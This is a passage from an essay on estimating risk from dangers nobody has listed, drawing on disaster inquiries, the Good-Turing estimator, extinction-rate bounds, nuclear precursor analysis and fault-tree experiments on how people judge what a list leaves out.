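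The programme cost roughly $225 million, including lawsuits. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion, so in purely financial terms the programme was worth trying if it had about a 3 per cent chance of preventing a loss of that size. It may have been better to make the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer, as one adviser suggested, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

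### Signals before disasters

The British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and drew on 84 official reports from about a decade of British accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that most of the accidents followed what he called an incubation period. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, describes this as a time when events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards build up unnoticed.

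One of the three disasters was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966 and killed 116 children and 28 adults. Part of the heap had already slipped in 1963, and a council engineer had written to the coal board that year about the danger to the school.

Turner found several shared causes, including rigid beliefs within institutions and a tendency to dismiss complaints from outsiders. Another was the "decoy", a well-defined problem that draws attention away from a vaguer and more serious one. At Aberfan, complaints focused on slurry (wet, fine waste) rather than on whether the whole heap was stable. A decoy can have the same effect as the bonus in the multitask model.

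The main objection is hindsight. Turner's sample contains only organisations that had a disaster, and investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the events that led to it. To learn whether the signals were useful, we would also need to know how often they occurred where nothing went wrong.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 industrial sites have a disaster. Inquiries find ignored signals at 9 of the 10, but similar signals also occurred at 297 of the 990 safe sites. A site with signals then had a 3 per cent chance of disaster (9 out of 306), about 20 times the risk at a site without them. The signals therefore deserved attention, but 97 per cent of the managers who ignored them would have had no disaster.

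In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) discusses organisations that had no effective system for learning from minor incidents. He argues that without one, people can recognise the precursors of a disaster only in hindsight. On this view, they miss the precursors partly because nobody keeps records. An organisation that logged every incident could compare the signals at its safe and unsafe sites, which Turner could not do from inquiry reports.

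Turner's evidence makes it hard to treat most of these accidents as pure unknown unknowns, since somebody had usually seen a sign of trouble, though not necessarily understood the danger. If a worker notices a crack but never speaks to the engineer who knows that such cracks are dangerous, neither of them can list the danger, even though together they know enough to identify it.

### A list of emerging issues, ten years later

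A written forecast avoids the problem of hindsight. In 2009 the conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues held a horizon scan, an organised search for emerging issues, and published 15 that might greatly affect biodiversity. They looked for issues that few people knew about, and *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* shows that they kept this rule in later years.

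In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) checked what had happened to the 15. Five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

Eleven of 15, or 73 per cent, is an impressive result for obscure topics. But the sample is small, and a panel whose true success rate was anywhere from 45 to 92 per cent could plausibly have produced it. The reviewers also had no comparison group of obscure topics that the panel had rejected, so we cannot tell how much better than chance the panel did. Several other things could have inflated the score:

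- Sutherland led both the original scan and the review.
- The reviewers looked at attention in scientific journals and the news, which a topic can attract without doing much harm.
- The scan itself publicised the topics, so it may have caused some of the attention.

The review started from the 2009 list of 15 topics, so it also cannot show how many important developments the panel missed. If 40 issues became important to conservation over the decade, the panel found about a quarter of them (11 out of 40). If only 12 did, it found nearly all of them.

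Being on a list does not guarantee attention either. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that, after ten years, relatively few review articles had addressed some of the questions people considered highly relevant. Many of these questions concerned freshwater ecosystems or the effects of conservation projects.

### How much illness comes from measured risks

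The counts so far weight every case equally, but the surprise claim is about the amount of harm. The largest attempt to measure harm of any kind is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health lost in 204 countries and territories. It measures this loss in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness.

People lost 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in 2023, according to the GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. They attribute 45.5 per cent of the total to 88 risks that people could in principle reduce. High blood pressure accounts for 8.4 per cent of all DALYs, particulate pollution for 8.2 per cent, smoking for 5.8 per cent and lead exposure for 2.6 per cent.

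To attribute harm to a risk, researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody had a harmful level of exposure. In the simplest case, if a fraction *P* of people are exposed and exposure multiplies their risk by *R*, the attributable share is *P*(*R* − 1)/[1 + *P*(*R* − 1)]. If a quarter of people are exposed and their risk doubles, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent.

The study also assigns the other 54.5 per cent of DALYs to diseases and injuries, and doctors understand the causes of many of these. Mosquitoes, for example, are known to spread malaria but are not among the 88 risks. The 54.5 per cent is therefore not a measure of harm from unknown dangers. Some of it probably does come from causes that nobody has identified, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

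The 45.5 per cent also reflects what researchers know now. The 2010 edition covered 67 risks, and the 2023 edition added 50 new links between risks and illnesses, including one between particulate pollution and dementia. People were presumably developing dementia from dirty air long before anyone suspected a link, so the share of harm that could have been traced to known risks back then was below 45.5 per cent.

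Nearly half of all lost health therefore comes from dangers that researchers have already identified and measured, which is some evidence against Adams's law. But between 2010 and 2023, the age-adjusted rate of harm fell for all but three of the 25 leading risks. It fell by 54 per cent for unsafe sanitation and 50 per cent for unsafe water. It rose for high body weight and drug use, and probably for high blood sugar. There is no matching group of unmeasured risks to compare them with, so the trend cannot show that measurement caused the improvement.

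All these figures depend on models that fill large gaps in the data. The epidemiologist Prabhat Jha told Think Global Health that one edition's estimates of risk factors and trends were "not reliable" because the models rely on sparse data. But the broad conclusion that familiar risks cause a great deal of illness would hold even if the estimates contained large errors.

### When a few events do most of the harm

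A single year is a poor sample of harms that are rare but very large. COVID-19, for example, had largely dropped out of the global totals by 2023. Ordinary flu kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, but the 1918–19 pandemic killed 40 to 50 million, as many as ordinary flu kills in 80 to 200 years.

A power law is a simple model of such harms. If we measure every event in units of the smallest one, the fraction of events larger than *x* is 1/*x*^*α*. A smaller exponent *α* means a heavier tail. When *α* is greater than 1, the largest fraction *p* of events causes this share of the total harm:

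*S* = *p*^(1 − 1/*α*)

When *α* is 1.25, the largest 1 per cent of events are on average about 40 times (0.01^(−1/1.25)) as large as the average event, so they cause about 40 per cent of the harm. If *α* were 2, they would cause only 10 per cent.

Heavy tails also make quiet periods misleading. With an exponent of 1.25, the average event has a size of 5, but half of all events are smaller than 1.74. Judging the danger by the median event would underestimate the average by about two thirds.

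Wars have an even heavier tail. In a 2018 study of 95 wars between states since 1823, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated a value equivalent to an *α* of about 0.53 for the larger wars. The formula does not work when *α* is below 1, because the average keeps growing as the list gets longer. The largest war typically accounts for a large part of the total deaths, however many wars there are. In theory, when *α* is 0.53, the total should average about 2.1 times the deaths in the largest war. The Second World War caused roughly half of the battle deaths on the list, close to that prediction. A war cannot kill more people than there are, so the power law must fail for large enough wars.

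### Large harms that people expected

Taleb is therefore right that a few events can outweigh all the others. But a power law describes only how large events are, not whether anyone expected them. Five of the deadliest harms of the last 125 years differ widely in how far people expected them. The five are hand-picked, and the death tolls are rough.

| Harm | Deaths | Had people conceived of it beforehand? |
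|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1900–1977 | 300 million | Yes, for centuries |
| Smoking, 1900–2000 | 100 million | Not when cigarettes first spread, but before most of the deaths |
| Second World War | 70 million | Yes, many people predicted another war |
| Influenza, 1918–19 | 45 million | Pandemics yes, such a deadly strain no |
| AIDS | 44 million | No, the virus had spread for decades before doctors noticed the disease in 1981 |

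Unconceived dangers caused 8 per cent of these deaths if only AIDS counts as unconceived, 26 per cent if smoking does too, and 34 per cent if the 1918 pandemic is also included. Smallpox, which people had known about the longest, killed more people than the other four combined.

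## Estimating the risk from dangers nobody has listed

A historian drawing up that table in 1975 would have left out AIDS because doctors had not yet noticed it, and today's version leaves out anything that is still killing people unnoticed. Researchers can estimate the risk from some dangers without identifying them, using how often new kinds of accident occur, how long humans have survived, how often safety calculations contain mistakes, and how close nuclear plants have come to disaster. Each method relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

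### Kinds of accident seen only once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the best-known method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher (*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, 2022). The standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is *n*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of events recorded and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once (*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, 2026).

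Suppose a factory has logged 200 accidents, and 12 kinds of accident have happened exactly once. The estimated chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or about 6 per cent.

The rule works because rare kinds of accident that appear once in the log resemble rare kinds that don't appear at all. If a kind makes up a fraction *p* of all accidents, the chance that it is missing from a log of *n* accidents and then comes up next is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it appears exactly once in the log is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), and dividing that by *n* gives almost the same expression as the first. Adding up over all kinds gives the rule, and nobody has to know how many kinds there are.

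On average the estimate is too high by less than 1/*n*, or half a percentage point for the factory. Chance is a larger source of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case average squared error of about 0.61/*n*. With 200 accidents, the typical error could be as high as about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate.

A related formula predicts how many new kinds will turn up. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, wondered how many new species another two years would bring. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and George Toulmin later showed that the expected number of new species is the number caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on with alternating signs, which comes to about 75.

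Somebody has to decide what counts as a kind of accident, whereas butterflies already come in species. If the factory counts all fires as one kind, it will have few kinds seen only once and the estimate will be low. If it separates fires by cause, room and time of day, nearly every accident will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 per cent.

The estimate also ignores how much harm each kind of accident does. Suppose 1 accident in 10,000 is of a kind that does 100,000 times the usual damage. A log of 200 accidents would have a 98 per cent chance of containing none of these. If every other kind appears in the log at least twice, the estimate for new kinds is zero, although the missing kind accounts for 91 per cent of the expected harm. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about how common the various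 kinds are, no method can reliably estimate the share made up of unseen kinds to within a small percentage of its true value, however much data it has.

Finally, the estimate works only if the next accident comes from the same mix of dangers as the earlier ones, and a new machine changes that mix. Some harms also never enter a log. Lead, for example, built up in people's blood for decades without anybody recording an accident.

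### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the total natural risk of extinction could be from how long humans have survived, without sorting dangers into kinds. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

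| Record of survival | Length in years | Annual risk that would make survival a 1-in-10 event | Annual risk that would make it a 1-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
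| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The bound covers every natural danger that humans faced over that time, named or not. Anyone who made the calculation in 1950 would have included asteroid impacts, even without having thought of them. The headings give the chance of survival at a given risk, not the chance that the risk is that high. Someone with strong independent evidence of a higher risk could reasonably doubt the bound in the 1-in-10 column, but would find it hard to reject the one in the 1-in-a-million column.

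One objection is that nobody could have observed anything else. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this kind of bias with a toy model. A similar model, with invented numbers, starts with 100 Earth-like planets, half of which suffer a giant impact. Scientists eventually appear on all 50 planets that escape, but on only 5 of the 50 that are hit. Scientists would therefore find evidence of an impact on 5 of their 55 planets and estimate the chance of one at about 9 per cent, when it was really 50 per cent.

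Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk were high, even the survivors would usually have a short history. Suppose the annual risk were 1 in 1,000 and a species typically needed a million years to develop science. Nearly all such species would die out first, and the few that succeeded would have taken only about 1,000 years on average. Humans have existed for much longer than that, which is evidence of a low risk even after allowing for the bias. If science is equally likely to arise in any year, allowing for the bias raises the strict upper bound on the annual risk for modern humans only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

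Their reply fails if science takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If no species could develop it in less than 195,000 years, everyone able to ask the question would have survived that long, and a 200,000-year record would contain only 5,000 years of evidence. The strict bound would then be about 1 in 360. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

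Other species provide a better check, because scientists could exist today whether or not most other mammals had died out early. Even the highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite gives each species about a two-in-a-million chance of extinction per year, well below the bound for modern humans. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

The bound does not cover dangers that are new or growing. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but that rules out only annual extinction risks above about 1 in 35, the level at which surviving that long would have had a 1-in-10 chance. For a technology invented last year, survival rules out almost nothing. A natural danger that technology has made worse is an intermediate case. A natural disease could pose a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of extinction today only if modern conditions such as air travel had multiplied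 the old risk by at least 14.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. Both numbers are guesses, so the comparison is much less reliable than the upper bound on natural extinction risk. That bound also doesn't limit the risk of disasters that humanity survives, such as the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people.

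### When the calculation might be wrong

For a new technology, the only figure available is often a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full risk is:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

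Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, but if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying those two chances gives a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that the report failed to predict because of a flaw. The full risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

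A one-in-a-thousand chance probably understates the risk that the report is flawed. Journals retract about 6 biomedical papers in every 100,000, but according to one statistical model, they would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results had errors. Most errors are harmless. For example, the survival paper, which Ord also co-wrote, gives 1 in 200 million as the chance of lasting 200,000 years at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000. Its own formula gives about 1 in 485 million, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

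Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Their main example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose unexpected yield they attribute to the neglect of lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick have called that explanation false. If they are right, the explanation is itself an example of a flawed argument.

Particle physics offers a better example. In 1999 physicists calculated that RHIC, a new American collider, had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, more than a million times the calculated risk. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth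 having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would have been left to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

Physicists have given even smaller figures for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist put the chance that it would create a dangerous black hole at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, almost all the remaining risk is in the second term of the formula.

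That term contains the method's weak point, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and a reported risk of one in a billion, the answer could be almost anything:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Full risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this number should be for the collider. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. For example, a bridge may stand even if there is a mistake in the engineer's proof that it will. The formula therefore gives us good reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate, but it doesn't work well for calculating a replacement.

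A safety case is stronger when it rests on several arguments that can fail independently. Physicists gave three arguments that black holes would not be dangerous: they should evaporate, they would be unable to lose their electric charge if they did not, and dense stars would already have been destroyed if such objects were dangerous. If each argument had a 1-in-100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if all three shared an assumption with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 1,000. The same correction applies to the 1946 calculation that a bomb could not ignite the air.

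### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have been able to compare calculated risks with experience. In 1975 the American government's Reactor Safety Study traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A committee that reviewed the study recommended using real data as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then began a programme to search plants' incident reports for precursors, events that could have led to severe core damage if more had gone wrong.

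For each precursor, analysts estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage. They use an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that they took the failure rates for the branches from plants' own records. They then add up the chances of core damage and divide by the number of reactor-years to estimate the accident rate.

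Near misses provide much more information about the rate of accidents than a clean record does. Suppose plants have run for 500 reactor-years without core damage, but have had 20 near misses with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing it, three with a 1-in-100 chance and one with a 1-in-10 chance. These chances add up to 0.15, so the estimated rate is 0.15/500, or about 1 in 3,300 per reactor-year. If we knew only that there had been no accidents, we could rule out only rates above 1 in 217, because at those rates the chance of having no accidents in 500 reactor-years is less than 1 in 10.

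In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, a memo to a licensing board, Novak reported the first results, an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. That is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, though the comparison is imperfect because severe core damage is a broader category than a complete melt. Much of the estimate came from three events, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did damage the core. American plants had run for only about 400 reactor-years, so that one accident implies a rate of about 2.5 per 1,000, which is within the estimated range.

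The NRC analysis found that many of the older study's estimates of how often individual systems failed were within a factor of ten of the plants' experience. But errors of that size matter when an accident requires several failures in a row. If each of two failure rates is three times too low, the calculated accident rate is nine times too low.

The rate of core melts observed worldwide falls between the two estimates. Reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the best-known core melts are those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima. Those five melts give a rate of roughly 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, about five times the 1975 figure, although the reactors differed greatly in design.

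Precursor counts fail when the event tree is missing a branch. Analysts score a near miss by working out what else would have had to go wrong, so they will give a low score, or none, to an event that could have led to disaster by a route missing from the tree. The NRC therefore gave the programme a second aim, to search the reports for accident sequences that risk models had missed or predicted badly. Studying near misses this way can add a danger to the list before it causes a disaster. Turner's inquiries did the same for the ignored signals he found, but only after the disasters had happened.

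### The "something else" entry

People trying to identify the cause of a harm from a list of suspects face a similar problem. Suppose the biologists investigating the dead coho near Seattle had started by giving disease a 45 per cent chance of being the cause, pesticides 45 per cent and "something else" 10 per cent. Suppose they then got test results that had a 1 per cent chance of occurring if disease was the cause and a 2 per cent chance if pesticides were. To update these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, they would also need the chance of those results if the cause was something else. The probability of "something else" would fall to 7 per cent if that chance were 1 per cent, but rise to 79 per cent if it were 50 per cent.

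Nobody can calculate how well an undescribed cause predicts a test result. The biologists could still conclude that pesticides had become twice as likely as disease, because the unknown number cancels out of that comparison. But the actual cause was not on their list, and they could not have learned that by comparing the listed causes.

In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard told Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of assigning probabilities to hypotheses, that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete. He added that people can never list every hypothesis (reprinted in Error Statistics, *G.A. Barnard*, 2015). *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) includes a catch-all for the hypotheses nobody has thought of, and gives it a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. When somebody thinks of a new theory,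 the method splits it off from the catch-all. This openly allows for unlisted theories, but it doesn't show how much probability the catch-all should have had.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks history suggests it should often be large. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after ruling out the rivals they knew of. They had not thought of another theory that fitted the evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from all over the body carried inherited traits to the reproductive organs. He did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

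Stanford's critics reply that far more scientists are searching today and that most of the research ever done is recent, so the failures of Victorian scientists may be a poor guide to the present. He answers that modern funding and peer review favour safe extensions of existing ideas. His argument is strongest for fundamental theories, since an engineer listing the ways a pump can fail has a much better chance of completing the list than a scientist listing the alternatives to such a theory.

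Even in Stanford's kind of case, it can be hard to tell an unconceived alternative from a neglected one. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating, which nobody then knew about. Geophysicists now think the movement of hot rock inside the Earth explains more of it, and the engineer John Perry had suggested such movement to Kelvin in 1895.

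### Planning for surprises without describing them

A person who suspects that a list of dangers is incomplete still has to decide what to do. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anybody can make sense of a single entry covering every possibility they have missed. They propose a more modest entry, which covers only the surprises the person thinks may emerge later. There is good reason to include one when a situation is new, complicated, or similar to earlier situations that produced surprises.

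Their main example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose a government gives a 90 per cent chance to the outcomes it can list, which have an average value of +10, and a 10 per cent chance to surprises. The listed outcomes contribute +9, so the plan breaks even if the surprises average −90. A government that accepts the other numbers but rejects the plan must expect the surprises to average worse than −90. The calculation can't establish how bad the surprises would be, but it makes clear what the disagreement over the plan is about.

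Steele and Stefánsson also defend a consistency rule for people who expect to learn of new possibilities. If you think further research is equally likely to lead you to estimate the risk at 2 per cent or at 8 per cent, you should estimate it at 5 per cent now. A regulator therefore cannot consistently report a risk of 1 per cent while expecting later discoveries to raise it. The rule does not specify what the regulator should expect to discover, and Steele and Stefánsson found no general rule for how beliefs should change once a new possibility appears.

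Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, doubts that we should always put a number on unforeseen consequences. His argument is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. Suppose the consequences they can foresee add up to a gain of 10, but reasonable guesses about the rest range from a loss of 30 to a gain of 20. The total could be anywhere from −20 to +30. He considers it arbitrary to pick one number from that range, and concludes that impartial concern gives these people no reason to prefer one action to another. One of his examples is work to reduce the risk from AI.

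DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, collects replies to the argument. William MacAskill and Nate Soares suggest that if we don't know which way the unforeseen consequences point, we should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is not evidence that they balance exactly, and that discovering a single new consequence would upset the balance. Another critic argues that people make everyday decisions sensibly even though these also have unforeseen consequences. DiGiovanni replies that in those cases people understand the mechanisms and have a record of success. If a filter for road runoff brings a gain of 10, and its unforeseen effects on the stream could add or subtract at most 2, it is worth having either way.

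DiGiovanni's reply doesn't make clear when a decision becomes too unfamiliar to support a best guess, and different people will judge that differently. But the example shows why his argument is a much smaller problem for a regulator than for a philanthropist planning for the next million years. He accepts that people can act on more local aims.

### What can be bounded without a name

The firmest of these bounds come from a record of exposure, such as years of survival or of running reactors. A new technology has no such record, but people can create one by using it on a small scale first. Suppose 1,000 people take a new drug and none suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent, so the rate is probably lower, whatever the cause of harm. This is the survival formula with patients in place of years.

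This bound still allows for the drug harming up to 30,000 people if 10 million take it. It also applies only to the people and the period that the trial covered. A trial of thalidomide that followed only the adults who took it could have missed the birth defects it caused. Starting small doesn't protect against a danger that spreads by itself, such as an escaped virus, because the first exposure may lead to all the rest.

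None of these methods gives the total risk from unlisted dangers over the coming century, because many of those dangers would come from technologies with little or no track record. Toby Ord relied on his own judgement when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30.

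## How well people judge what is missing from a list

Ord's figure is a guess about what his own list leaves out. Nobody can check it yet, but psychologists have tested how well people make such guesses by removing entries from a list and asking how much was missing.

### A car that won't start

The best-known test is in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The psychologists drew one for a car that fails to start. Six branches covered the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh covered "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to divide the delays among the branches.

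Some students saw the full tree. Others saw one with three of the six named branches missing, and should have moved the missing share to "all other problems". The instructions even warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for both groups:

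| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students mostly gave the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

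On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", while the students moved only 16 per cent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

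In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This may be the more worrying result for a safety engineer, because an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer.

However, nobody compared the answers with garage records. The benchmark was the answers of people who saw the full tree, so the experiment shows that people are inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth.

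People may make this error for at least three reasons. They may not think of the missing causes. They may think of them but assign them to a branch that is still there, for instance by counting a loose starter cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations by observing separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them, and by varying how credible the tree seemed. Failing to think of causes was a widespread problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust in the tree explained none of the error.

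### Why naming a danger makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is:

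*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*)/[*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

The theory's main assumption is that a vague description usually gains support when somebody "unpacks" it into specific parts. Suppose people are judging what is wrong with a car, and "battery" has a support of 4 while "all other problems" has 2. They would put the chance that the battery is to blame at 67 per cent. If "all other problems" becomes "fuel, ignition or anything else", with supports of 2, 2 and 1, its total rises to 5 and the battery's chance falls to 44 per cent, even though nothing about the car has changed.

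Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect among 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50 per cent. The others saw a list that also named a kidney infection, pelvic inflammatory disease and appendicitis, which is a well-known cause of such pain. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

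Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a heart attack patient to 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each how likely one of four outcomes was. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for dying later within a year, 55 per cent for living one to ten years and 69 per cent for living longer. These add up to 164 per cent. No doctor forgets that a patient might live for five years, so merely naming an outcome must have given it extra weight. When there were only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or not, the averages from two groups of medical students added up to 99 per cent.

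Unpacking can also change what people do. Medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32 per cent did.

Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into unlikely examples could make the whole category seem less likely. A safety team that illustrated "something else" with three far-fetched disasters might therefore underestimate the risk from that whole category.

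People can underestimate a danger while it is missing from a list and then overestimate it once somebody adds it. The Tel Aviv doctors overestimated all four outcomes compared with the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar problem in the 1970s, when geneticists publicly raised remote, hypothetical dangers of moving genes between organisms. The scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and leading researchers soon regretted mentioning them.

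### Error bars that were too short

Physicists have to judge what is missing whenever they publish a measurement, because the error bar, a range that probably contains the true value, should allow for mistakes they haven't noticed. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published ranges for the speed of light and other physical constants with later measurements, and found that the true value lay outside the range too often. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792.5, so the error was more than four times the stated uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues show the same problem in estimates of the electron's mass.

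Repeating a measurement reveals random scatter, but not an error that shifts every reading in the same direction. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron was too low by about three times his stated uncertainty, largely because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. He knew that viscosity mattered, because it was in his formula. An error bar can therefore be too short even when the scientist listed the source of error but underestimated it, so counting how often error bars fail doesn't show how often a source was missing from the list.

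Engineers have done no better. In a 1976 study described by Slovic and colleagues, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50 per cent chance, and the errors had been independent, there would have been a 1 in 128 chance of all seven missing. In experiments with many kinds of people, ranges that should have missed the answer 2 per cent of the time missed it 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

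The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used the same procedure to set its ranges. The committee that reviewed it was certain the ranges were too narrow but couldn't say by how much. Also in 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems at once, because their control cables ran too close together. An engineer who treated the five systems as independent would have thought this almost impossible.

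### Whether reminders help

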